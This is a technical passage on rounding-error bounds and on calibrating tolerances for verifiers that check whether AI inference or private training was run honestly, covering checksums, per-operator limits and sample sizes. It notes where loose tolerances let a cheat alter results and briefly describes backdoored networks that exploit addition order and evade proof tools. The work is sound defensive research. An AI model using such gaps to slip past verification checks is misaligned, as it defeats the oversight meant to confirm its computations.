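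$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1-u}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2}{1-\zeta}} .$$

Dividing the allowed failure probability among everything that has to hold at once gives these values for n = 4,096 in 32-bit arithmetic:

| What has to hold at once | Allowed chance of failure | λ | Factor on the sum of absolute products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One inner product, by the martingale argument | 6.7 × 10^-4 | 4.0 | 1.5 × 10^-5 |
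| One inner product, by the 2019 argument | 6.7 × 10^-4 | 5.7 | 2.2 × 10^-5 |
| 2 million inner products, by the martingale argument | 10^-6 | 7.6 | 2.9 × 10^-5 |
| Any number, worst case | 0 | none | 2.4 × 10^-4 |

A one-in-a-million failure rate over the whole operator roughly doubles the tolerance and still leaves it eight times tighter than the worst case.

### When rounding errors do not behave randomly

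All these probabilities depend on a model of rounding. A GPU that repeats the same additions on the same inputs makes the same errors, so 99.93% is not a frequency over re-runs. Mary (2019), in *Sharper and smaller error bounds*, quotes Hull and Swenson's 1966 caveat: "There is no claim that ordinary rounding and chopping are random processes." They asked only whether the random model describes what happens well enough. *Probabilistic Error Analysis For Sequential Summation of Real Floating Point Numbers* (2021) likewise notes that its bound applies to a probabilistic model of the errors rather than the errors themselves.

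Independence is the easier assumption to relax, because the martingale argument needs only mean independence, meaning that each error averages zero given the earlier ones. Connolly, Higham and Mary prove in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that stochastic rounding satisfies this condition. Ordinary rounding to the nearest number may not.

Repeated values break the assumption most clearly. If a 32-bit running total starts at 2,048 and 0.1 is added ten thousand times, the result is 3,048.98 instead of 3,048, an error of 0.98. Between 2,048 and 4,096, 32-bit numbers are 2^-12 apart, and 0.1 is 409.6 of those steps, so every addition rounds up to 410 steps and makes the same error. With λ = 4, the probabilistic bound is 0.07 and the worst-case bound is 1.8, so a verifier using the probabilistic bound would accuse an honest provider. Such inputs can occur by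 accident, for instance when a long stretch of a tensor holds one repeated padding value.

Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, notes that the zero-mean assumption fails when values are identical. The paper's tool, numoracle, tests GPU kernels by calculating an acceptance range for each output from the inputs and the declared number formats. Its fixed-input mode drops the zero-mean assumption and uses worst-case bounds throughout. A verifier could similarly use the probabilistic bound for ordinary inputs and the worst-case bound whenever a provider disputes the result.

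Milder bias can also accumulate. Bhola and Duraisamy replace Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which uses the variance of the errors as well as their maximum size, and they allow the errors to have a nonzero mean. Their factor is

$$\hat\gamma_n = \exp\!\left(t + n|\hat\mu|\right) - 1,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the mean of log(1 + δ) and t grows roughly as √n times its standard deviation. If the errors are spread evenly between −u and u, the bias is negligible, and at n = 4,096 and 99.93% confidence the factor is about 150u. The Higham and Mary factor at the same confidence is 256u. But if each operation errs by u/10 on average, the bias term adds another 410u and accounts for most of the bound. The verifier therefore needs some estimate of the bias, and rounding theory alone doesn't supply one.

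### Errors inside one operator: the softmax

Most operators are more complicated than an inner product, so the verifier has to combine the errors from several steps. Yao and colleagues do this with a template for each type of operator. Each step multiplies the errors in its inputs by the slope of the function at that point and adds its own rounding error.

Their worked example is the softmax, which turns a vector of n scores into probabilities. It subtracts the largest score, exponentiates, and divides by the total:

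$$m = \max_j x_j, \quad z_i = x_i - m, \quad e_i = \exp(z_i), \quad S = \sum_j e_j, \quad y_i = e_i / S .$$

Writing ε for the error limit on each quantity, the template goes through these steps:

1. The maximum picks out an existing number, so it adds no error.
2. The subtraction adds $\varepsilon_{z_i} \le u(|x_i| + |m|)$.
3. The exponential has slope $e_i$, so it passes on $e_i\,\varepsilon_{z_i}$. The template allows another $2u\,e_i$ for the library's approximation of the exponential, which gives $\varepsilon_{e_i} \le e_i\,\varepsilon_{z_i} + 2u\,e_i$.
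4. The sum adds its own rounding error and passes on the errors of its terms: $\varepsilon_S \le \tilde\gamma_{n-1}\sum_j e_j + (1 + \tilde\gamma_{n-1})\sum_j \varepsilon_{e_j}$.
5. The division inherits errors from both of its inputs and rounds once more: $\varepsilon_{y_i} \le \varepsilon_{e_i}/S + e_i\,\varepsilon_S/S^2 + u\,y_i$.

For example, suppose there are 4,096 scores between −20 and 20 in 32-bit arithmetic. The subtraction error is at most 40u, which becomes a relative error of 42u after the exponential. The sum adds 256u at λ = 4 to a weighted average of the 42u errors, for a total of 298u. The division brings the limit on each probability to 42u + 298u + u = 341u, a relative error of about 2.0 × 10^-5, most of which comes from summing so many terms. With the worst-case γ in step 4, the limit would be 2.5 × 10^-4.

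The template is looser than necessary in two steps, the subtraction and the division. A correctly rounded subtraction errs by at most u|x_i − m|. For a score of 19 and a maximum of 20, that is u, but the template allows 39u. In the division, the template treats the errors in e_i and S as unrelated, although S includes e_i. When one probability is 0.99, an error in its e_i changes the numerator and denominator by nearly the same proportion, so it almost cancels. The true sensitivity is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, but the template uses 1 + 0.99 = 1.99.

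Shi's tool tracks rounding errors that several quantities share, so it can avoid this kind of double counting. On 13 operators from three libraries, it raised no false alarm in 33,960 honest runs on each of two GPU types, which rules out a false alarm rate above roughly 0.01% on inputs like those in the tests. On one of the GPUs it caught 116 of 124 deliberately faulty kernels, while four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. These were software tests of small operators, and nobody was trying to evade the check, but the results suggest calculated bounds can be tight enough to use.

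### Carrying bounds through layers

A verifier that compares only the model's final outputs needs a bound for the whole network. The standard method carries the bound forward one layer at a time. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, state it for networks in which each layer multiplies its input $h_{\ell-1}$ by a weight matrix $W_\ell$, adds a bias vector $b_\ell$, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). With $\varepsilon_0 = 0$,

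$$\varepsilon_\ell = |W_\ell|\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \gamma_{n_\ell}\Big(|W_\ell|\big(|h_{\ell-1}| + \varepsilon_{\ell-1}\big) + |b_\ell|\Big),$$

where $n_\ell$ is the number of inputs to each unit, plus one for the bias. The first part is old error that the weights amplify, and the rest is new rounding error. ReLU never increases an error, so it adds nothing.

In a wide network, this amplification soon makes the bound useless. Suppose each layer has 4,096 inputs of size about 1, and random weights with mean zero and standard deviation 1/64, a common scale. The absolute weights feeding each unit add up to about 51, so each layer multiplies the error bound from the layer before by about 51. With the worst-case γ, the bound is 0.012 after one layer, 0.65 after two and 33 after three, while the activations are still of size about 1. With 1.5 × 10^-5 in place of γ, the bound after three layers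 is still 2.1.

Real errors grow far more slowly than the recursion's bound, because the recursion takes absolute values of the weights and so allows for errors whose signs match the weights of every unit at once. When the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel in each sum, and weights of this size leave the error vector's magnitude about the same. Yao and colleagues measured errors between GPUs at each depth of three models and saw no systematic growth. Their protocol narrows a dispute to a single operator whose inputs both sides accept and applies the bound there, so it doesn't carry bounds across operators.

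For small networks, the recursion can still guarantee correct answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply it to a network of 513 weights that reads Roman numerals from 1 to 3,999. Its exact answers clear the decision threshold by at least 57 times the bound, so its 32-bit answers are correct in any order of addition. The paper also identifies networks that need no tolerance because every partial sum is exact in any order. In these networks, the weights and inputs are short binary fractions that can be rescaled to whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms in each sum then total at most 2^24. Ordinarily trained networks will almost never qualify, because their weights use all their digits.

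Beuzeville and colleagues avoid the growth by bounding a different quantity. The backward error is the smallest relative change to the weights and inputs that would make the computed output exactly correct. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix A and applies an activation function φ,

$$\hat y = \varphi\big((A + \Delta A)x\big), \qquad |\Delta A| \le \gamma_{\,n + \ell/\kappa}\,|A| .$$

Here ℓ measures the rounding error of the activation function in units of u, and κ is the function's condition number, the relative change in its output per relative change in its input. Applying this to each layer produces a separate limit on each layer's weights, and the limits do not multiply with depth. The probabilistic version replaces n + ℓ/κ with $\lambda\sqrt{n + \ell^2/\kappa^2}$. Flat activation functions make the bound large, because a tiny rounding error in the output corresponds to a large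 change in the input. For the tanh function at an input of 5, κ is about 0.0009 and ℓ is 2, so the activation adds as much to the deterministic bound as about 2,200 extra additions.

The limits have to hold for every weight at once, so the failure probability regains the factor that the martingale argument removed for a single inner product, now equal to the number of weights in the network. Even so, for 70 billion weights and a one-in-a-million failure rate, λ only has to be about 8.9. At a width of 4,096 in 32-bit arithmetic, and ignoring the activation term, an honest run then gives the output that exact arithmetic would give for a model whose weights each differ by at most 0.0034%. The theorem covers plain feed-forward networks without attention, so this figure is only indicative for a language model. A check built on the bound must also accept deliberate weight changes of that size,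 since the verifier can't tell them from rounding.

The verifier multiplies the backward error by the condition number of the whole network to get the difference in outputs. The condition number includes any amplification by the layers, and it depends on the model and the input.

### Thresholds for matrix-product checksums

A verifier that has both inputs and the output of a matrix product C = AB can test it without redoing it. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) describes the usual method, algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT):

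1. Add up each column of A, and each row of B.
2. Take the inner product of these two vectors.
3. Add up all the entries of C.
4. Compare the two totals.

For A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], the column sums of A are (4, 6) and the row sums of B are (11, 15). Their inner product, 44 + 90 = 134, equals the sum of the entries of C = AB, 19 + 22 + 43 + 50. For square matrices of size 4,096, this check takes about 1,400 times less arithmetic than computing the product.

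In floating point, the two totals differ slightly even when the product was computed honestly, because they add the same numbers in different orders, so the check needs a threshold. Worst-case thresholds are very loose. Braun and colleagues published a probabilistic one, A-ABFT, in 2014, but Gao (2026) reports in *V-ABFT* that its thresholds are still 160 to 4,200 times the actual rounding error. V-ABFT models the difference between the two totals directly, using variance estimates. Its thresholds are about 7 to 20 times the actual error in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and 48 to 158 times in bfloat16. It raised no false alarms in the tests.

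Gao also finds that the kernel can use a relative threshold of about 10^-6 if it compares the totals before rounding the output to a low-precision format, but needs about 10^-3 if it compares them afterward. An outside verifier normally sees only the stored output, so it has to use the looser threshold unless the provider runs the check inside its own kernel.

ABFT was designed to detect hardware faults. A cheat who adds 0.5 to one entry of C and subtracts 0.5 from another leaves the total unchanged and passes. The verifier can guard against this by multiplying the rows and columns by random weights, chosen after the provider has committed to C. The threshold would then also have to account for the weights.

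### Bounds that describe a different computation

A rounding-error bound covers only the computation it was derived for. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) examines programs that prove properties of neural networks. Many of these programs use interval arithmetic, which computes a lower and an upper limit at each step, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The final interval always contains the exact result, and it also contains the floating-point result if the deployed network adds in the same order. But Szász and colleagues prove that if the deployed system may add in any order, there are always inputs and an order that give an honest result outside the interval. A verifier that computes an interval using its own order of addition could therefore reject an honest provider whose kernel uses a different order.

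The γ_n bound covers every order, so it does not have this weakness, but it can be very permissive. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives either 0 or the exact answer, 1, depending on the order. The absolute values add up to about 2^25, so the bound allows an error of about 4 and accepts anything from −3 to 5. Szász and colleagues use effects like this to build backdoored networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic. None of the proof programs they tested detected the backdoors. A tolerance check on the operator would not help, because both 0 and 1 are honest results. The model's author can plant such a backdoor, but a provider running agreed weights can't.

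Changing the precision invalidates even the order-independent bound, because it changes u. A bound with u = 2^-24 does not cover a kernel that stores its partial sums in 16 bits, even if the final output is a 32-bit number. Shi therefore has the tester write a precision plan that fixes the format of every stored value and the format in which each sum accumulates, but leaves the order of addition free. A kernel that rounds anywhere the plan does not, such as a split-K kernel that saves its partial sums in low precision, does not count as a correct implementation. A provider and verifier who want to use these bounds need to agree on such a plan before the run.

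## Measuring honest discrepancy across hardware and software

Rounding theory gives the verifier limits that are either safe but very wide, or tight but dependent on assumptions about bias that only data can check. The verifier therefore also has to build a calibration set by running honest jobs and recording how much their results differ. If an honest run exceeds the theoretical worst-case bound for the agreed number formats, some kernel is probably rounding where the precision plan does not allow it, and the verifier should find out why before widening the tolerance.

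### Which factors to vary

The calibration runs should vary everything an honest provider may change, as well as the inputs, because the inputs determine the amount of cancellation and bias.

| Factor | Settings to include |
| --- | --- |
| GPU type | Every type the provider may use |
| Library and driver version | Oldest and newest allowed |
| Batch size | From 1 to the server's maximum |
| Parallel split | Every GPU count in use |
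| Inference engine | Every engine allowed |
| Input family | Code, mathematics, conversation, long runs of padding |

The kernel belongs on this list too, but the library usually chooses it, so the verifier should log which kernel ran. A run with missing records is hard to use later. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), a study of cryptographic proofs for parts of a language model's inference, lists the GPU, driver and CUDA version for its tests on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Lim and Yong did not record the CPU model or the software versions for their 70-billion-parameter run, so the full configuration behind those results is unknown.

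The weights, the tokens, the precision plan, the distance measure and the verifier's reference configuration should stay fixed. The reference run of Guo and colleagues, for example, follows the provider's tokens.

### Crossing the factors

The simplest plan starts from a baseline and changes one factor at a time, but it can't detect factors that interact. Suppose the verifier measures the average base-10 logarithm of the discrepancy in four configurations (invented numbers):

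| | Batch size 8 | Batch size 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same GPU type as the verifier | −4.0 | −3.4 |
| Different GPU type | −3.0 | −2.8 |

Starting from the top left, changing the GPU adds 1.0 and changing the batch size adds 0.6. A verifier who measured only those two changes separately would predict −2.4 for both together. The actual figure is −2.8, so the prediction is 2.5 times too large. With other numbers, the prediction could just as easily be too small, which would lead the verifier to accuse honest providers.

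With all four cells, the verifier can split the spread between GPU type (rows), batch size (columns) and their interaction. The overall mean is −3.3. The row means are −3.7 and −2.9, each 0.4 from the overall mean, and the column means are −3.5 and −3.1, each 0.2 from it. Adding the row and column effects to the overall mean predicts each cell to within 0.1, and the remaining difference is the interaction. The squares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, so GPU type accounts for 76% of the spread between cells, batch size for 19% and the interaction for 5%. Matching the GPU type would therefore narrow the honest spread most.

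The same method extends to more factors. With G for the GPU type, B for the batch size and I for the input,

$$\log_{10} d = \mu + G + B + (GB) + I + e,$$

where (GB) is the interaction and e is whatever remains. Every configuration should process the same inputs, so that a difference between configurations cannot come from one of them having had easier text. Discrepancies of exactly zero have no logarithm, so the verifier should report their share separately.

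The number of runs in a full grid grows quickly. Four GPU types, three library versions, four batch sizes, three parallel splits, two engines and five input families make 1,440 combinations. Screening the factors first takes fewer runs. For example, seven factors with two settings each have 128 combinations, but a standard fractional design needs only 16 of them to estimate each factor's separate effect without mixing it with any two-factor interaction. The design does mix some interactions with each other, so the verifier then runs a full grid on the two or three factors that matter most.

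The shares help identify where to reduce the spread, but they can't be used to set the tolerance, because false accusations depend on the largest discrepancies in each provider's own configuration. Suppose ten GPU types are equally common and one of them produces every honest discrepancy above the tolerance. If the false accusation rate is 1% over all runs, it is 10% for providers who use that GPU.

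### Measured effects of batch size

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how much batch size alone changes the logits of five open-weight models in bfloat16. They ran the same request both in a larger batch and through deterministic kernels whose results do not depend on the batch, then took the largest difference among the top 50 logits.

| Model | Largest shift | Median shift | Threshold that restored determinism |
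| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.13 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.88 | 0.51 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.21 | 1.66 | 8.0 |

The largest shift varies eightfold between models, and it is smaller for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the 7-billion-parameter version. The verifier therefore can't infer one model's honest spread from another's.

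The last column reflects the system's purpose of making greedy decoding reproducible. MarginGate recomputes a token with deterministic kernels whenever the gap between the top two logits is below a threshold. Two logits that each move by up to ε can close a gap of 2ε, so Chu and colleagues used twice the largest measured shift (about 1.8 for Llama-3.1-8B), but only to choose a range of thresholds to test. They then tested thresholds that doubled each time and kept the smallest one that made every sequence match.

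For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.7% of sequences still differed at a threshold of 2.0, and none did at 4.0. Raising the threshold affects only steps whose gap lies between the two values, so some step with a gap of at least 2.0 must have changed its token. That takes a shift of about 1.0 or more, but the largest shift in the calibration measurements was 0.91, so a sample can miss the largest honest discrepancies.

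Tokens changed far less often than logits. Up to the first disagreement in each run, 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens changed. The rate varied with the type of input. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.67% on competition mathematics, 0.86% on school mathematics and 1.27% on programming problems. Most of the tests filled the batch with copies of one prompt, which does not happen on a real server. In a check on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 0.53% with mixed prompts and 0.48% with copies, so using copies seems to matter little, at least for that model.

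The errors also did not build up along the text. Chu and colleagues tracked the attention keys and values stored for each token. In every model, the difference from the deterministic run stayed flat until the two texts first differed by a token, then jumped by a factor of 12 to 82. A calibration run that lets the texts diverge will therefore record large discrepancies caused by the different tokens rather than by rounding.

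### Measured effects of devices and engines

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, tested embedding models, which turn text into vectors so that a search system can find similar passages. Their verifier recomputes vectors that someone else has supplied, possibly on a different kind of machine. The models were the small MiniLM and the larger BGE-M3, and the machines were an Apple laptop, a Raspberry Pi and a desktop computer with an NVIDIA GPU.

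| What changed between the two runs | Largest difference in any coordinate |
| --- | --- |
| Batch size, PyTorch, 32-bit | About 10^-7 |
| Batch size, PyTorch on the GPU, 16-bit | About 10^-4 |
| Batch size, ONNX Runtime on one x86 machine, 32-bit | 0 |
| x86 or ARM processor, ONNX Runtime, 32-bit | 1.9 × 10^-7 |
| NVIDIA GPU or x86 CPU, MiniLM | 4.3 × 10^-7 |
| NVIDIA GPU or x86 CPU, BGE-M3 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |
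| Batch size, ONNX Runtime, dynamic 8-bit | Up to 0.03 |

Batch size affected the discrepancy in PyTorch but not in 32-bit ONNX Runtime, another inference engine. Tests that vary one factor at a time can miss this kind of interaction. With ONNX Runtime as the baseline, they would have shown no effect from batch size. The model also mattered, and on the same desktop the discrepancy between devices was 23 times as large for BGE-M3 as for MiniLM.

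The 8-bit result is much larger because dynamic quantisation sets its rounding scale from the contents of the batch, so one person's text changes the rounding of another's. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used this setup to compare 8-bit and 32-bit vectors for 1,745 passages, in batches of 32, and set the cut-off at 0.904, the cosine similarity that 99.9% of the passages exceeded. Repeating the run with the same settings gave identical vectors, but using batches of 64 changed individual coordinates by up to 0.03, so the cut-off applies only to the batch setting that produced it.

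They also calibrated a narrower kind of tolerance for vectors stored as 8-bit codes. The verifier recomputes each coordinate and its code, and accepts a neighbouring code only if the recomputed value lies within a small guard width of the boundary between the two codes. With no guard, about 99% of honest MiniLM vectors and about 91% of honest BGE-M3 vectors passed. The smallest tested widths that accepted every honest vector were 3 × 10^-7 for MiniLM and 3 × 10^-6 for BGE-M3, on both the desktop and the Apple laptop. This is good evidence that the widths carry over between those two machines, but the tested widths were coarsely spaced.

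### How many runs the verifier needs

Suppose the verifier sets the tolerance at the largest discrepancy in n honest runs. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that the probabilities stay the same when they are shuffled, the next honest run is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1. So

$$P\big(d_{n+1} > \max(d_1,\dots,d_n)\big) \le \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The result holds whatever the shape of the distribution of honest discrepancies. More generally, the chance that a new honest run exceeds the k-th largest discrepancy from n earlier runs is at most k/(n + 1). A verifier that sets several tolerances, each at the largest discrepancy from the same n runs, has to add up the chances of exceeding each one. With three tolerances and 32 runs, the false accusation rate can be up to 9%.

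This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the verifier might have drawn, and an unlucky set can do worse. To find a limit for one set, suppose the runs are independent and the true false accusation rate is p. The chance that none of the n runs exceeds the tolerance is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is known as the rule of three. It holds for a tolerance fixed in advance that no run exceeded, and also for a tolerance set at the largest run.

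| Honest runs, none above the tolerance | Average chance that the next one exceeds it | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.1% | 26% |
| 32 | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.10% |

Tail percentiles depend on very few observations. The 99.9% cut-off from 1,745 passages is set by the two or three lowest similarities, and two honest passages fell below it. Even if the passages were independent draws, the true share of honest passages below the cut-off could be about 0.36%.

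These rules fail if something distinguishes the new run from the old ones, such as a GPU type that the campaign did not include or a different kind of input, which can be especially troublesome in low-precision formats. They also fail if the verifier counts observations that are not separate. A matrix product may have 2 million output entries, but they share one kernel, one order of addition and the same errors from earlier layers. For estimating an average, m observations with correlation ρ between every pair are worth only

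$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, the 2 million entries are worth about 100. However many there are, they are worth at most 1/ρ, and they give no information about a GPU that did not produce them.

Repeated runs can make a sample look larger than it is. Thinking Machines ran the same matrix product a thousand times, which counts as one observation of the honest spread. Comparing runs in pairs also inflates the count, because 10 runs make 45 pairs, which are not independent. Lim and Yong report 20 comparisons from 10 repeated inference runs, so a rule-of-three limit should use a sample size of at most 10 unless the comparisons used different inputs. The safest method is to reduce each run to one number, such as its largest discrepancy, and count runs. The verifier should also keep some whole runs out of the calibration set to test the finished tolerance.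 Climate modellers build calibration sets from ensembles of runs with slightly different starting conditions.

### A full calibration for private training

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, calibrated a verifier for differentially private training. This kind of training limits what the finished model can reveal about any one person's data. It shortens each example's gradient to a maximum length C (clipping) and adds random noise to the average. The noise makes the model worse, so a trainer might secretly leave it out. In this system an untrusted GPU computes the average clipped gradient, and a secure enclave on the CPU adds the noise and updates the model. The enclave also recomputes a random 10% of the steps in 32-bit arithmetic and measures

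$$z = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{GPU}} - g_{\text{enclave}} \rVert_2}{C}.$$

For honest GPUs, z was tiny on most steps. On rare steps it was around ten times larger, typically because an example's gradient was almost exactly as long as the clipping limit, so a rounding difference noticeably changed how much it was shortened. A single tolerance would therefore either reject honest runs or let a cheat make large changes on every step without being detected. Ge and colleagues use a routing threshold instead. If z is below it, the verifier adds z to a running total and aborts when the total exceeds a budget. If z is above it, the verifier recomputes the step in 64-bit arithmetic, aborts if the difference is still too large, and otherwise counts the step as an escalation. The verifier also aborts the run if there are too many escalations.

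They set these limits in four stages:

1. On one pair of machines, a GPU and an enclave, they recorded 32 honest training runs, four for each of eight combinations of model and task. These runs showed the shape of the honest spread and established the rules for choosing the limits.
2. On the machines they meant to deploy, they recorded eight pilot runs, one per combination. They measured the 64-bit difference on every step and the 32-bit one on every tenth step.
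3. They applied the rules to the pilot runs, merged the results into one set of limits for each model family (RoBERTa and GPT-2), and froze them.
4. They announced one further run in advance, with a new random seed, and recorded every step of it.

Tolerances for an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset were calibrated separately, using four runs. The honest discrepancies had no heavy tail, so the classifier needed no 64-bit check.

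| | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | Image classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing threshold for z | 1.60 × 10^-3 | 1.74 × 10^-3 | 7.30 × 10^-4 |
| Hard limit | 1.185 × 10^-2 | 4.891 × 10^-3 | 1.459 × 10^-3 |
| Budget for the running total | 0.088 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Escalations allowed | 25 | 17 | 5 |
| False-abort probability on the calibration runs | 2.8 × 10^-9 | 8.7 × 10^-6 | 1.1 × 10^-4 |
| The same with the measured discrepancies 20% worse | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 4 × 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 2.9 × 10^-4 |

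The false-abort probability is the chance that the verifier rejects a given honest run, where the only randomness is which steps it happens to check. Let p be the checking rate, M the number of steps that would escalate and pass, H the number that would fail the hard limit, and Z the running total. Then

$$q = 1 - P(Z \le K_{\text{sub}})\; P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(M,p) \le K_{\text{amb}}\big)\; (1-p)^H,$$

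where K_sub is the budget and K_amb the number of escalations allowed. The three factors multiply because they concern separate steps and the verifier decides independently whether to check each one. The last factor is unforgiving: one honest step beyond the hard limit would give a false-abort probability of at least 10%, against a target of 0.1%. No honest step went beyond it on the deployment machines for the two language-model families. The first factor has no simple formula, so Ge and colleagues use the Chernoff bound

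$$P(Z > K_{\text{sub}}) \le \min_{\lambda>0}\; e^{-\lambda K_{\text{sub}}} \prod_t \left(1 - p + p\,e^{\lambda z_t}\right),$$

where the product covers every step below the routing threshold.

The announced run, a large RoBERTa model matching duplicate questions, had 22 escalating steps. Checking all of them would have stayed within the 25 checks allowed, so the whole risk came from the running total, and the bound on q was 4 × 10^-100. The pilot run for the same combination gave a much weaker bound of about 0.2. Nine in ten of its steps were unrecorded, so the calculation had to allow for large values among them. Ge and colleagues left that pilot out of the RoBERTa figure in the table.

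The figure of 4 × 10^-100 describes the verifier's random choices on one run and does not predict results for other runs. One successful honest run rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. Ge and colleagues call the figures in the table in-sample checks and report no false-abort estimate for GPT-2 or the image classifier. They also say that the four runs per combination in the first stage shared the same data order and differed only in a shifted stream of noise, so they vary less than independent runs would.

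GPT-2 has the smallest margin. On its worst pilot run, the expected running total was 73% of the budget, and the false-abort probability would miss its target if the measured discrepancies were 30% worse. Later timing runs with different GPU software gave average discrepancies of up to 1.23 times the calibrated ones. This is slightly outside the 20% sensitivity check, although Ge and colleagues say it is within it. The timing runs covered one epoch instead of ten, so they did not test the budget over a full run.

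For the image classifier, they used the rule of three to put an upper bound on the rate of escalations per step. For example, no escalations in 2,000 randomly checked steps would give a bound of 0.15%, or fewer than one escalation on average among the 500 or so steps checked in a full run. The rule is sound here because the checks are a random sample of the run's steps. The bound covers only those runs, not runs with a different GPU or dataset.

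### When to calibrate again

Ge and colleagues recalibrate if the GPU family changes, or if the hardware or software behind the verifier's own reference does. If the provider's training software changes, they run a smaller test first and recalibrate only if the honest discrepancies fall outside the calibrated range. Testing first is practical because software updates are frequent, but even a minor update needs the test because NVIDIA does not guarantee identical results between toolkit versions. Ge and colleagues' budgets also depend on the length of training, because the running total grows with every step.

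| Change | What the verifier should do |
| --- | --- |
| New GPU type | Calibrate again |
| New reference hardware or software | Calibrate again |
| New model or number format | Calibrate again |
| New driver, library or engine on the provider's side | Test, then calibrate again if the discrepancies have moved |
| Batch size or parallel split outside the tested range | Add the new settings to the grid |
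| New input family | Test, then calibrate again if the discrepancies have moved |
| Longer training run | Rescale any cumulative budget |

A tolerance needs testing on new inputs even where it seems to carry over. Chu and colleagues applied the thresholds they had chosen on competition mathematics to three other datasets, but for those they reported running time, not whether every sequence still matched.

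A short test that only counts runs above the tolerance will miss most changes. If an update pushes 1% of honest runs over the tolerance, the verifier needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. With 20 runs, it would reliably detect only a rate of about 14% or more. Comparing typical values is much more sensitive. If nothing has changed, each new run has about an even chance of exceeding the old median, so eight independent runs have only about a 1 in 256 chance of all exceeding it. Honest deployments could supply more runs for such tests, provided the verifier can exclude runs from dishonest ones.

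## Setting a separate tolerance for each operator and layer

Within one network, the honest spread can differ a thousandfold between operators. A verifier that applies a single tolerance everywhere has to fit the operator with the widest spread, which gives a cheat far too much room at the others. In this invented example, the verifier wants each tolerance to be three times the largest honest discrepancy:

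| Operator | Largest honest discrepancy | Its own tolerance | How much looser a global tolerance of 3 × 10^-4 is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix product | 10^-4 | 3 × 10^-4 | Equal |
| Layer normalisation | 10^-6 | 3 × 10^-6 | 100 times |
| GELU (a function applied to each number separately) | 10^-7 | 3 × 10^-7 | 1,000 times |
| Reshape | 0 | 0 | No limit |

The global tolerance is tight for the matrix product and 100 times too loose for layer normalisation. Someone could shift every output of the normalisation layer by 2 × 10^-4, 200 times the largest honest discrepancy, and still pass. A global tolerance of 3 × 10^-6 would catch this, but it would also reject honest matrix products.

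Real kernels differ by similar amounts. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, compared GPU kernels with 64-bit reference results and recorded the largest error in each test. For each operator and number format, Sarkar set the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of these errors. In 32-bit arithmetic this gave 9.2 × 10^-4 for matrix products, 1.4 × 10^-5 for layer normalisation and 7.2 × 10^-7 for GELU. The matrix-product tolerance is 67 times the one for normalisation and about 1,300 times the one for GELU.

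The new tolerances caught 82% of buggy test cases, up from 73% with the hand-picked tolerances they replaced. They also flagged 20 of 1,882 correct cases (1.1%), while the old tolerances flagged none. That false alarm rate is acceptable when testing software but not when accusing someone of tampering. At the same rate per operator, an honest run of a 1,000-operator network would exceed about 11 tolerances. The true rate could be higher, because Sarkar used the same correct runs to set the tolerances and to count the false alarms, all on one GPU model.

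### Why honest errors differ between operators

Long sums are the most obvious reason some operators produce more numerical noise than others. A matrix product adds up thousands of terms for each entry, while GELU works on one number at a time and involves only a few roundings. Reshaping, concatenating and looking up table entries only move numbers, so an honest provider and verifier who start from the same inputs get exactly the same bits, and any difference is evidence of a fault or tampering.

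Operators whose sums are equally long can still have different relative errors, because some sums have more cancellation, which raises the relative error. A matrix product adds numbers of both signs, so its terms can cancel. The sum inside a softmax has no cancellation because all its terms are positive.

Layer normalisation has short error paths but a sensitive division. For each row x it computes

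$$y_i = \frac{x_i - m}{s},$$

where m is the row's mean and s its standard deviation (real implementations add a small constant to the variance). Suppose the entries are close to 100 and differ from one another by only about 0.01. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 100 are 7.6 × 10^-6 apart, so two honest kernels can easily compute means that differ by that much. Dividing by 0.01 turns the difference into 7.6 × 10^-4 in every output of the row. If the mean were just above 1 and the standard deviation were 1, the same one-step difference would be 1.2 × 10^-7, which is 6,400 times smaller. A normalisation layer can therefore have a tiny honest spread on most rows and a large one on a few, and a calibration set without such rows will produce a tolerance that is too tight.

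Normalisation also spreads incoming errors. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) cites Xie and colleagues (2025), who injected errors into a language model's integer matrix products. Components followed by normalisation were much more sensitive, because one large error distorts the mean and variance and so changes the whole row. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) separates errors caused by layer normalisation from those that arise in attention, so that whoever runs the model can limit stabilisation to the few layers where normalisation is the main problem.

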